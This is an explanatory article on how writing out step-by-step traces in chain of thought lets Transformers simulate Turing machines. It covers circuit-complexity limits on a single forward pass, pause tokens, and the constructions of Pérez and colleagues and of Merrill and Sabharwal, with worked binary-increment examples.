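# Step-by-step program traces in chain-of-thought and the computational power of Transformers

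## Turing machines, Transformers and written-out reasoning

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one more token. To get a whole reply, a program repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Models do markedly better at arithmetic and symbolic problems if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). The model generates these steps as tokens and reads them back before it gives its answer.

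Writing out its reasoning also changes what the network can compute. One run of the network does a limited amount of sequential work, but many algorithms need more sequential steps as the problem grows. If the model writes down the algorithm's progress after every step, each run only has to work out the next step. This suggests that a Transformer with enough room to write could carry out any algorithm. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) list sixteen works that make some version of this claim, the earliest from 2019, and argue that many of the proofs establish something weaker. Judging who is right requires an exact definition of "any algorithm", which the Turing machine provides.

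### The Turing machine

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to prove that no general method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is derivable. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet that includes a blank. A head stands over one cell, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its transition function is a finite table that lists, for a given state and symbol under the head, the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one cell, and the next state. The machine halts when the table has no entry for the current state and symbol.

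The Open Logic Project has an online simulator whose examples include a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It has three states (named right, carry and done), three symbols (1, 0 and the blank) and six rules:

| State | Reads 1 | Reads 0 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | write 1, move right, stay in right | write 0, move right, stay in right | write blank, move left, go to carry |
| carry | write 0, move left, stay in carry | write 1, move left, go to done | write 1, move left, go to done |
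| done | no rule: halt | no rule: halt | no rule: halt |

Adding 1 to a binary number works like the method children learn for 199 + 1, with 1 in place of 9 as the highest digit. The method starts at the last digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0 and carrying, until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1.

Put 1011 (eleven) in cells 1 to 4, with the head over cell 1 and the machine in state right. The run takes eight steps:

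| Step | State | Head cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | New state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | right | 1011 |
| 2 | right | 2 | 0 | 0 | right | right | 1011 |
| 3 | right | 3 | 1 | 1 | right | right | 1011 |
| 4 | right | 4 | 1 | 1 | right | right | 1011 |
| 5 | right | 5 | blank | blank | left | carry | 1011 |
| 6 | carry | 4 | 1 | 0 | left | carry | 1010 |
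| 7 | carry | 3 | 1 | 0 | left | carry | 1000 |
| 8 | carry | 2 | 0 | 1 | left | done | 1100 |

The head is then over cell 1, the machine is in the state done, no rule applies, and the tape holds 1100 (twelve). The first four steps leave the tape unchanged and only move the head right to the blank in cell 5, which marks the end of the number.

In the usual notation, t(n) and s(n) are the worst-case numbers of steps a machine takes and tape cells it uses on inputs of length n. Here the worst case is a number whose digits are all 1s. The head crosses the n digits, turns round at the blank, crosses the digits again and writes a new leading 1, so t(n) = 2n + 2 and s(n) = n + 2.

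A task is computable if some Turing machine solves it on inputs of every length. The definition puts no limit on time or tape. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a limit would exclude functions merely because the machine ran out of time or memory. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for every problem that is computable in the everyday sense, some Turing machine computes it. The thesis implies that a system that can imitate every Turing machine can carry out every algorithm.

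The phrase "every length" is important. The six rules above add 1 to a binary number whether it has four digits or four million. A table of all sixteen four-digit binary numbers and their successors also gives the right answer for 1011, but it has no entries for five-digit inputs.

### What one run of a Transformer does

A forward pass runs the input through all the model's layers once and produces one next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the steps in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then performs two operations on the whole row of vectors.

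The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position i the layer computes a query vector q_i, and for every position j up to and including i a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, each by multiplying the vector at that position by a matrix of trained weights. The score s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_key measures how well query and key match. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1,

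α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),

and position i receives the sum of the value vectors under those weights. Many proofs put hard attention in place of softmax: it reads only the best-matching position and ignores the rest. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. When the last layer has finished, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token.

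Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the number of layers as a constant. This matches ordinary practice, since a trained model runs a ten-word prompt and a whole book through the same layers. Each layer does a great deal of computation, but nearly all of it happens in parallel, so the longest chain of operations that must run one after another stays short.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, bound the length of that chain. They break a model down into simple operations on at most two numbers each and find the longest path from input to output. Adding a thousand numbers takes about ten rounds on this measure, because pairs can be added at the same time, then pairs of sums, and so on. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, they get an upper bound of 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T operations on a text of T tokens. Doubling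 the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this bound. The sequential work per token therefore grows with the input, but so slowly that "fixed" is a fair description. It also hasn't grown much from one generation of models to the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a close variant of the measure and find no open-source chain-of-thought model above 17,000.

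Some newer designs let a Transformer do more sequential work before it produces a token. A looped Transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times per token, and Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model this way. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping, and its chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. As long as the number of loops is capped, the sequential work per token is still bounded, but the bound is higher. Latent reasoning is a bigger departure because the model feeds its internal vectors back into itself without turning them into tokens, and, as Sheffield and colleagues point out, each such step lengthens the hidden chain.

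### What reading tokens back adds

Within a forward pass, results travel upward through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones. Nothing that layer 40 computes can get back to layer 3. A generated token is the way round this: it comes out at the top of the stack and goes in again at the bottom on the next pass, where every layer can use it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". They write the process as a repeated function. If f(x) is the token that the model produces after text x, then

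f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two strings. After k rounds the text holds the input and k generated tokens, and the last of them can depend on a chain of k forward passes in a row. The number of layers stays put while k can grow with the problem.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that written steps help on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as composing a long series of permutations, and help most in models with few layers. Without written steps, a standard Transformer can solve only problems in TC0, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size with majority gates. The binary-increment machine's task is easy to do in parallel, because a digit of the answer differs from the same digit of the input only when every digit to its right is a 1, and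 attention can check all those digits at once. The machine is useful here because its whole run fits in a small table.

### Traces and precision

A trace is a chain of thought that records the successive states of a running machine or program. It could copy out the whole tape at each step, but it doesn't have to, since one step of a Turing machine alters at most one cell. A diff is a trace entry that records only what one machine step changed: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a trace of this kind, with one token per step, and so do Merrill and Sabharwal. For the input 1011 the eight diffs are

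(right, 1, R), (right, 0, R), (right, 1, R), (right, 1, R), (carry, blank, L), (carry, 0, L), (carry, 0, L), (done, 1, L).

The machine's six rules can produce only five distinct diffs, all of which occur here, so five extra tokens in the vocabulary are enough for numbers of any size. But the diffs leave out two columns of the table, the head's position and the symbol it is reading. The model has to recover both from the input and the earlier diffs every time it produces the next one.

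To recover them, the Transformer mostly has to count and tell positions apart, which requires enough precision, meaning the number of bits used to store each number inside the model. Adding 1 to a 1,000-digit number can take 2,002 steps, so the text runs to about 3,000 tokens, and 12 bits are enough to number them all. For a million-digit number, it takes 22 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore allow their Transformers a precision proportional to log(n + t(n)), which is modest but grows with the length of the run, whereas the precision of a trained and deployed model is fixed.

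### Three separate questions

The question "Can a Transformer carry out any algorithm?" combines at least three separate ones, each with a different kind of evidence.

Expressivity is the question of whether suitable weights exist. Theorists answer it much as they would for a programming language, by constructing weights that simulate an arbitrary Turing machine and proving that the construction works. Merrill and Sabharwal did this with one generated token per machine step, under certain assumptions about attention and normalization. Such proofs involve no training, and their weights need not resemble those of any model in use.

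Cui and colleagues start from the textbook definition, under which a class of systems is Turing complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the class contains a system that computes the same function. Each of these systems must therefore accept inputs of any length. A model with a context window of 2,000 tokens can attend to at most 2,000 tokens when it produces the next one, so the 3,000 tokens of the 1,000-digit example don't fit. For any given length, some model has a large enough window, but that is a statement about a family of growing models. Cui and colleagues instead consider what people deploy, which is one Transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, plus a context manager, the fixed procedure that decides which tokens the model sees once the text no longer fits. They hold that only a result about this fixed combination should be called Turing completeness.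 Their terminology is debatable, since people call programming languages Turing complete even though laptops have finite memory. But the distinction is real, and a proof about the growing family doesn't show that the fixed system is Turing complete.

The last question is learnability, or whether training finds the weights. Any training set is finite, but a model that has learned the algorithm should also handle inputs longer than those in the set. Length generalization means staying correct on inputs or traces longer than any seen in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, define learnability precisely for an idealized learner. The learner is trained until it predicts the right next token in every text of up to n tokens, counting the input and the trace so far. The task is learnable in their sense if,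 once n is large enough, the model is also right on every text up to some longer test length, which may be any chosen function of n. With one token per step, training on binary numbers of up to ten digits gives texts of at most 32 tokens, and a test on twenty digits requires up to 62. A model with a perfect score on the ten-digit numbers may have learned the six rules or something else that matches them up to that length, and only a test on longer numbers can distinguish the two.

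## What a Transformer can compute without writing intermediate steps

A trace uses tokens, so it is only worth writing when the model can't get the answer in a single forward pass. Binary increment is easy to do in parallel and needs no trace, but other tasks seem to require sequential steps. Theorists separate the two kinds of task by comparing a forward pass with a Boolean circuit.

### Circuits of small depth

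A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate combines input bits or the outputs of earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer, 0 or 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task on inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta require these families to be uniform, meaning that one simple procedure builds the circuit for any n. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and such a family can compute things that no Turing machine can.

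The three classes that matter here all limit the size to a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

AC0 circuits have constant depth and use NOT, AND and OR gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Binary increment is in AC0. A digit flips when every digit to its right is 1, and one AND gate per digit checks this. In 1011, the second digit from the left has 1 and 1 to its right, so its gate outputs 1 and the digit flips from 0 to 1. The first digit has 0, 1 and 1 to its right, so its gate outputs 0 and the digit stays 1. Incrementing a million-digit number requires gates with more inputs, but no more depth.

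TC0 also has constant depth but adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. With added constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether the number of 1s reaches any given threshold. To check whether four bits are all 1, for instance, take the majority of those bits and two extra 0s. Majority is provably not in AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger.

In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n. A tree of such gates can combine a million bits in twenty layers. Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026), in *Topology inside NC^1*, equivalently define NC1 as the class of functions that have Boolean formulas of polynomial size. NC1 contains everything in TC0, but nobody knows whether it contains anything more.

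### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

A circuit can simulate a Transformer one layer at a time if the Transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number in O(log n) bits.

Most operations in a layer combine only a few numbers. If a text has 1,000 tokens and each number has 10 bits, the product of two numbers depends on 20 bits. A circuit two or three gates deep can contain the whole multiplication table, which has about a million rows. In general, for a text of n tokens, a function of c · log₂ n bits has nᶜ possible inputs, so its table is polynomial in n for any constant c.

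The exception is attention's weighted average, which adds as many as n numbers at once. No table of polynomial size covers that sum, so the circuit needs majority gates to count the 1s in each binary column of the n numbers. A constant number of further gate layers combines the column counts into a total. Each Transformer layer therefore becomes a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a constant number of them keeps the depth constant, so the whole forward pass is in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this bound to several works, among them Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) and Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2025), which gives it for uniform circuits.

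The bound holds for any weights, so training can't get a model past it. But it depends on precision and on the type of attention. If each number has a constant number of bits, or if the model uses hard attention that reads a single position, the circuit no longer needs majority gates, and the model can compute only functions in AC0.

### Parity

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof in 1984 that no AC0 circuit computes it, so Transformers with constant precision cannot compute it either. A TC0 circuit can compute it by testing in parallel, for every odd number k up to the string's length, whether the number of 1s is exactly k, and combining the results with one OR gate. Each test takes two comparisons. For example, 1011 has exactly three 1s because "at least three" is true and "at least four" is false.

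A Transformer with ideal weights can also compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. One attention layer is enough to count the 1s. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) constructs seven layers that divide one small whole number by another and return the quotient and remainder. Each position first computes the remainder of its own index, and the model then looks up the position whose index equals the number being divided. Dividing the count of 1s by 2 gives the parity, so a model with around ten layers can handle strings of any length n, provided that its precision grows with log n and it uses idealized attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions.

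Weights that compute parity provably exist, but training tends to miss them. Flipping any one bit flips the answer, but in a 1,000-bit string it changes the average that attention computes by only a thousandth. The weights have to amplify that difference into opposite outputs, and the difference shrinks as the string grows. Hahn and Rofin argued in *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that weights for functions of this kind sit at isolated points in the space of possible weights. This would explain why Transformers have trouble learning parity, and more trouble extending it to longer strings. Whether writing out a running parity fixes this depends on the format of the trace, which a later section covers.

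### Boolean formulas and permutations of five objects

A Boolean formula with its values filled in, such as ((1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0)) AND 1, evaluates to 0 or 1 (here 1). The obvious method works from the innermost brackets outwards, and the brackets can nest almost as deep as the formula is long. A cleverer method needs only logarithmic depth, so the problem is in NC1. It is also as hard as any problem in NC1, because every such problem has a polynomial-size formula for each input length, and a solver can write the input bits into that formula and evaluate it. Formula evaluation is therefore NC1-complete, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

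The other standard test is to track a row of five objects through a long list of rearrangements and report the final order. The 120 possible rearrangements form a group called S5, and the final order is given by the product of the list. A tree can compute this product in logarithmic depth by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is as hard as evaluating formulas, even though there are only 120 orders to distinguish.

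The proof builds an AND gate out of rearrangements. Let σ move every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Let τ move the object in place 1 to place 3, from 3 to 5, from 5 to 4, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. Include σ and its reversal only if x = 1, and τ and its reversal only if y = 1:

| x | y | List of moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | σ, τ, undo σ, undo τ | every object ends up in a new place |
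| 1 | 0 | σ, undo σ | nothing moves |
| 0 | 1 | τ, undo τ | nothing moves |
| 0 | 0 | none | nothing moves |

In the first row, the object from place 1 goes to 2, then 1, then 5, then 3. The whole list moves the five objects in a single cycle, as σ or τ does alone, so it can replace σ or τ inside a larger AND. A similar trick handles NOT. Each level of nesting makes the list about four times longer, so a formula of depth c · log₂ n becomes a list of at most about n²ᶜ moves, which is polynomial in n. The construction fails with four objects because nothing moves after three levels of nesting. TC0 circuits can compute products of rearrangements of four objects.

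### The conjecture behind the limits

A fixed-depth Transformer can't evaluate every Boolean formula, or track five objects through a list of any length, unless TC0 = NC1. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

The relationship between TC0 and NC1 still appears to be an open question as of early December 2026, although AI systems settled several old complexity questions that autumn. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) described it as open on November 10. Later that month AI companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that this result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the theory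 results that OpenAI released in October, and none of its forty theory headings is about TC0 and NC1.

The question of whether TC0 and NC1 differ may not stay open for long, but the older techniques are far from settling it. Constant-depth circuits with AND gates, OR gates and gates that count modulo 6 are no more powerful than those with majority gates. Yet Allender and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out that small, nonuniform circuits of this kind solve every problem solvable in exponential time. The belief that TC0 and NC1 differ could also be wrong. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many theorists were just as sure that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, but it turned out to be 9/4.

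### Repeating the layers

All of these limits assume that the depth stays fixed while the input grows. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to overcome them. They prove that a Transformer can recognize any regular language by repeating one block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applying nine final layers. Regular languages are the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass over the input. Tracking five objects is one of them and takes 120 states. The repeated block does the pairwise combining described above. For a list of 1,000 rearrangements, it runs ten times, so the whole computation uses 89 layers in a single forward pass. The weights are the same for every n, and only the number of repetitions changes.

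If the layers don't have to share weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n tokens. An ordinary model with ideal weights could therefore handle up to 64 tokens with 32 layers and 262,144 tokens with 80 layers. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding up. So a limit that holds for "inputs of every length" may not affect a deep model on inputs of practical size.

A similar construction decides whether a path connects two points in a network, a problem that is probably harder than anything in NC1. According to the paper, an 80-layer model can handle networks of up to 2.1 billion points. This figure is less practical than it looks because the construction also needs n³ blank padding tokens for a network of n points, or about two million for only 128 points.

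Extra width doesn't have the same effect, because a fixed-depth model stays inside TC0 as long as its vectors grow only polynomially with n. A very short trace doesn't either. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only n^(c · log₂ V) possible traces of length c · log₂ n, so a constant-depth circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have produced. The gain in power described in the next section therefore requires a trace longer than logarithmic in n.

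Experiments with trained models roughly confirm the difference between depth and width. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary models, without loops, to compute products of even permutations of five objects. The 60 even permutations are as hard as the full 120 because Barrington's construction uses only even ones. The training data was 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, and for each model size they recorded the last position at which the best model was still 95% accurate. Doubling that length took 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theory. Their fitted line gives about 23 permutations for a model with 6 layers and about 310 for one with 24. Doubling the width of the 6-layer model added only about seven permutations, although this estimate rests on four widths. The tests stayed within the training lengths, so they don't show whether any of these models learned a method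 that works on longer sequences.

### Pause tokens

If a longer text helps, it may be only because it gives the model more tokens to compute on, whatever they are. Researchers can test this idea with pause tokens, which are tokens without content, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. Each one adds a position at which every layer computes.

Adding pause tokens, such as dots, increases what a Transformer can compute to a limited extent. A model with vectors of fixed size has limited room on an input of n tokens, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n² or n³ gates. Pause tokens provide the missing room. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that Transformers with polynomially many pause tokens can compute exactly the functions in TC0 at logarithmic precision, and exactly those in AC0 at constant precision. Since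 parity is not in AC0, a constant-precision model cannot compute it with any polynomial number of pause tokens.

Pause tokens let a Transformer do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A pause token is the same whatever the layers have computed, so it carries nothing from the top of the model back to the bottom. The paper proves that at constant precision, for every fixed depth, some greater depth can compute strictly more, even when both models get polynomially many pause tokens. Unless TC0 = NC1, no fixed-depth model with logarithmic precision can track five objects through lists of rearrangements of every length, even with polynomially many pause tokens. With ideal weights, a trace with one token per rearrangement, each recording the current order of the objects, is enough, because at each step the model only has to apply one rearrangement to the order it last wrote.

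## How one generated token can stand for one Turing machine step

One token per rearrangement is enough to track five objects, because a vocabulary can have a token for each of the 120 possible orders. No vocabulary has a token for every possible Turing machine tape, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits alone. The model could copy out the whole tape after every step, but for the binary-increment machine on a 1,000-digit number, that would take up to 2,002 copies of about 1,000 symbols each, or about two million tokens.

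The model writes one diff per step instead of copying the tape. This is enough because every symbol on the tape comes from either the input or an earlier step, so the text already contains it. When the model needs a symbol, it works out which earlier token holds it.

### Working out the seventh diff

After six steps on the input 1011, the text consists of the four input digits and six diffs. The model has to compute the last column below, which is not in the text.

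| Step | New state | Symbol written | Move | Head cell during the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | R | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | R | 2 |
| 3 | right | 1 | R | 3 |
| 4 | right | 1 | R | 4 |
| 5 | carry | blank | L | 5 |
| 6 | carry | 0 | L | 4 |

Producing the seventh diff takes four operations:

1. Recover the state. The latest diff contains it: carry.
2. Find the head's cell by adding up all past moves. The head started on cell 1 and has made four moves right and two left, so it is on cell 1 + 4 − 2 = 3.
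3. Find the latest write to that cell. The head was last on cell 3 at step 3, which wrote a 1. Had no step written there, the symbol would be the input digit for that cell, or a blank beyond the end of the input.
4. Apply the rule table. In state carry, reading 1, the machine writes 0, moves left and stays in carry, so the next token is (carry, 0, L).

A longer run has more moves to add and more writes to search, but attention does both in parallel, so the number of layers can stay the same however long the run gets.

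### The four operations as formulas

The formulas below come from *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), with the steps renumbered to start at 1. Let c_j be the head's cell at step j, m_j its move (+1 for right, −1 for left), and i the latest finished step. The model is about to produce step i + 1.

The state needs no search. The latest token is the one the model has just read in, so its vector already contains the state.

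To find the head's cell, one attention layer gives every earlier step the same score and uses the move as the value. Equal scores produce a plain average:

(1/i) Σ_j m_j = (c_{i+1} − c_1) / i.

After six steps this is (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. Adding the starting cell divided by i gives c₇/6 = 3/6. The model now has the cell number divided by the number of steps. It can't recover the cell number by multiplying by the number of steps, because a feed-forward network built from piecewise-linear units can't multiply two varying numbers exactly. The next operation therefore has to work with fractions.

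To find the latest write, the query at step i and the key at each earlier step j are

q = (c_{i+1}/i, 1/i, 1/(3i²)) and k_j = (1/j, −c_j/j, 1/j²),

and their product is

q · k_j = (1/(ij)) · (c_{i+1} − c_j + 1/(3ij)).

The score is −|q · k_j|, so hard attention picks the step whose product is closest to zero. If step j was on a different cell, the product is at least 2/(3i²) in size. If it was on the same cell, the product is at most 1/(3i²), so a match always beats a mismatch. For the seventh diff, i is 6 and the head is on cell 3:

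| Earlier step j | Cell c_j | 3 − c_j | q · k_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | −0.041 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | −0.066 |
| 6 | 4 | −1 | −0.028 |

Step 3 wins, and the value vector there holds the symbol it wrote, 1.

The small term 1/(3ij) breaks ties between writes to the same cell. If the machine returned to cell 4, the trace would hold two writes to that cell, a 1 from step 4 and a 0 from step 6. Without the extra term, both would score zero and attention would average the two symbols. With it, a match at step j has the product 1/(3i²j²), which is smaller for later steps, so attention selects the 0 from step 6.

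Cells that the head has never visited need separate treatment. The head moves at every step, so the latest finished step is never a genuine match for the current cell. In the proof the tape extends only to the right, so a new cell lies to the right of all the visited ones, and the latest step then has the product closest to zero. The model can therefore read a blank whenever the search returns the latest step. This happens at step 5 of the example, when the head reaches cell 5 and the search returns step 4.

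To get the input into the trace, Pérez and colleagues require the machine to begin by sweeping over the whole input from left to right, as the increment machine does in the state right. During the sweep, attention fetches each input symbol by its position, and the machine writes it back unchanged. The trace then contains a write for every input cell, so the search above works for those cells too.

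For the rule table, the feed-forward network has one unit for each pair of a state q and a symbol s. The unit computes

max(0, [state = q] + [symbol = s] − 1),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 when both match and 0 in every other case. The increment machine has nine pairs, six of which have rules. The outgoing weights of the unit for (carry, 1) switch on the entries for "carry", "0" and "left".

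Pérez and colleagues run these operations in a slightly different order. Their token records the state, the symbol under the head and the previous move. The first layer applies the rule table to every token so far to get the writes and moves, the next layer adds up the moves, and the last finds the symbol the head will read. A machine with three states and three symbols needs vectors of only 29 numbers.

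### The first proofs and what they assumed

This construction first appeared in a conference paper, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019). In both versions, the Transformer follows the original 2017 design, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output while attending to the encoder's results and its own earlier output. The proof uses one encoder layer and three decoder layers. It assumes hard attention, the unusual score −|q · k|, and position vectors containing i, 1/i and 1/i². The model computes with fractions of unlimited precision, although the 2021 paper adds that a number of bits proportional to log T is enough for a machine running T steps.

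This proof needs the position values. Without them, an encoder that lets every position attend to every other can detect only the proportions of the symbols in its input. It gives the same result for aabb and aaabbb, so it can't tell whether the number of a's is even. Pérez and colleagues also use this to argue that fixed precision rules out Turing completeness, because a fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position values, and these only enlarge the alphabet. The argument applies only to their way of encoding positions. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) encodes positions relative to the current token and gives a Turing-complete construction with fixed precision, but needs a longer trace.

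Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, found a shorter proof using recurrent neural networks, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision. Their network keeps the tape as two stacks, one for each side of the head, and stores each stack as a single fraction. In base 4, with the digit 3 for a 1 and the digit 1 for a 0, the string 1011 becomes 0.3133, which is 223/256. The top symbol is a 1 exactly when the fraction is above one half. To remove it, the network multiplies the fraction by 4 and subtracts the leading digit, which gives 31/64, the code for 011.

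Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a Transformer with one encoder layer and one decoder layer can carry out the same updates. At each step, attention fetches the next input symbol and the feed-forward network computes the next hidden state. They also prove that position values are unnecessary if each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The model can then track what fraction of the text so far each symbol makes up. Only the newest symbol's fraction goes up from one position to the next, so the model can identify that symbol.

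This proof differs from a written trace in two ways. Each stored symbol takes two bits, so a tape of 1,000 cells needs about 2,000 bits in one number, whereas the diff construction needs a multiple of log T. The decoder also takes its own output vector as its next input. That vector can take infinitely many values, so it isn't a token from a finite vocabulary, and the process is closer to latent reasoning than to chain of thought. Pérez and colleagues avoid the second difference in the 2021 paper by requiring every output vector to come from a finite set.

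The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) call the claim that Transformers are Turing complete, stated without its assumptions, "too informal". They replace it with the claim that a decoder with averaging hard attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps can simulate a Turing machine.

### The layer-norm hash

Today's language models have only a decoder, and they use layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard length. This is a problem for the proof of Pérez and colleagues, because a model that keeps shrinking its vectors can't represent the unbounded number i. Merrill and Sabharwal removed the encoder and used layer normalization to make the search work. Let M be any Turing machine that runs for at most t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t(n) is at most a polynomial. They proved that there is a decoder-only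 Transformer that, given the input x, generates t(n) tokens, each of which is a diff, and then the output M(x), one token per symbol.

The machine has a read-only input tape, several work tapes and an output tape. Each diff therefore contains one written symbol for each writable tape and one move for every tape. Separate attention heads read the input tape and search for the latest write on the other tapes.

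The model can compute its own position without any position values. If position i attends equally to all i earlier tokens, with the value 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, it gets 1/i. Averaging the moves in the same way gives h/i, where h is the number of the cell the head is on. Because the denominator changes with position, the same cell is represented by different values. If the head is on cell 3 at positions 7 and 10 of the text, the model gets 3/7 and 3/10, and it has to treat both as the same cell.

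The layer-norm hash solves this. Merrill and Sabharwal define it as

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y),

where layer_norm subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its length. The mean of these four numbers is always zero, so only the division has any effect, and it cancels the common denominator:

φ(h/i, 1/i) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

The result depends only on the cell h, so 3/7 and 3/10 lead to the same four numbers. For two cells q and k, the product of their hashes is

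(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 when q = k and is smaller in every other case. In geometric terms, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows that point to (q, 1) and (k, 1). For cell 3 against itself the score is 1, against cell 4 it is 0.997 and against cell 2 it is 0.990.

The arrows get closer together for distant cells. The score for cells 999 and 1,000 is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, so it rounds to 1 in a 32-bit number. Hard attention still picks the right cell if the precision grows with the length of the run, as the theorem assumes.

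Ties need a separate device here too. The model takes 1/j and the same quantity for the three positions before j, and combines them into

1/(j−3) − 3/(j−2) + 3/(j−1) − 1/j = 6 / (j(j−1)(j−2)(j−3)).

It lowers the score of the token at position j by a hundredth of this. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/j⁴, so the latest of several matching writes has the highest score. The penalty is also too small to let a write to the wrong cell outscore a write to the right one, because the tape head needs at least h moves to reach cell h, and by then j is large and the penalty is tiny. The attention head returns the diff and the hash of the token it found. If that hash differs from the query's, the machine has never written to the cell, and the model reads a blank.

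The theorem rests on three departures from an ordinary Transformer:

- Saturated attention, a form of hard attention that splits its weight evenly among the best-matching positions.
- Strict causal masking, under which a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. Otherwise the search would always end at the current token, whose own key matches its query perfectly.
- Projected pre-norm. Standard models normalize the whole vector before each layer. Here a layer can pick out a few numbers, such as (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i), and normalize only those. An earlier version of the paper didn't match standard pre-norm, as David Chiang pointed out to the two researchers.

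The construction also needs the whole trace in the context window, because the most recent write to a cell may be thousands of tokens back. The window therefore has to grow with the length of the run.

### How power grows with the number of tokens

Since one token can do the work of one machine step, the number of generated tokens acts like running time. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some Transformer can solve with t(n) generated tokens. Let TIME(t(n)) and SPACE(t(n)) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve within that many steps or tape cells, up to a constant factor. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

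TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n),

and that CoT(t(n)) also lies within time n² + t(n)², up to logarithmic factors. The left-hand side is the simulation theorem, so it needs the three special assumptions. The upper bounds hold with or without them.

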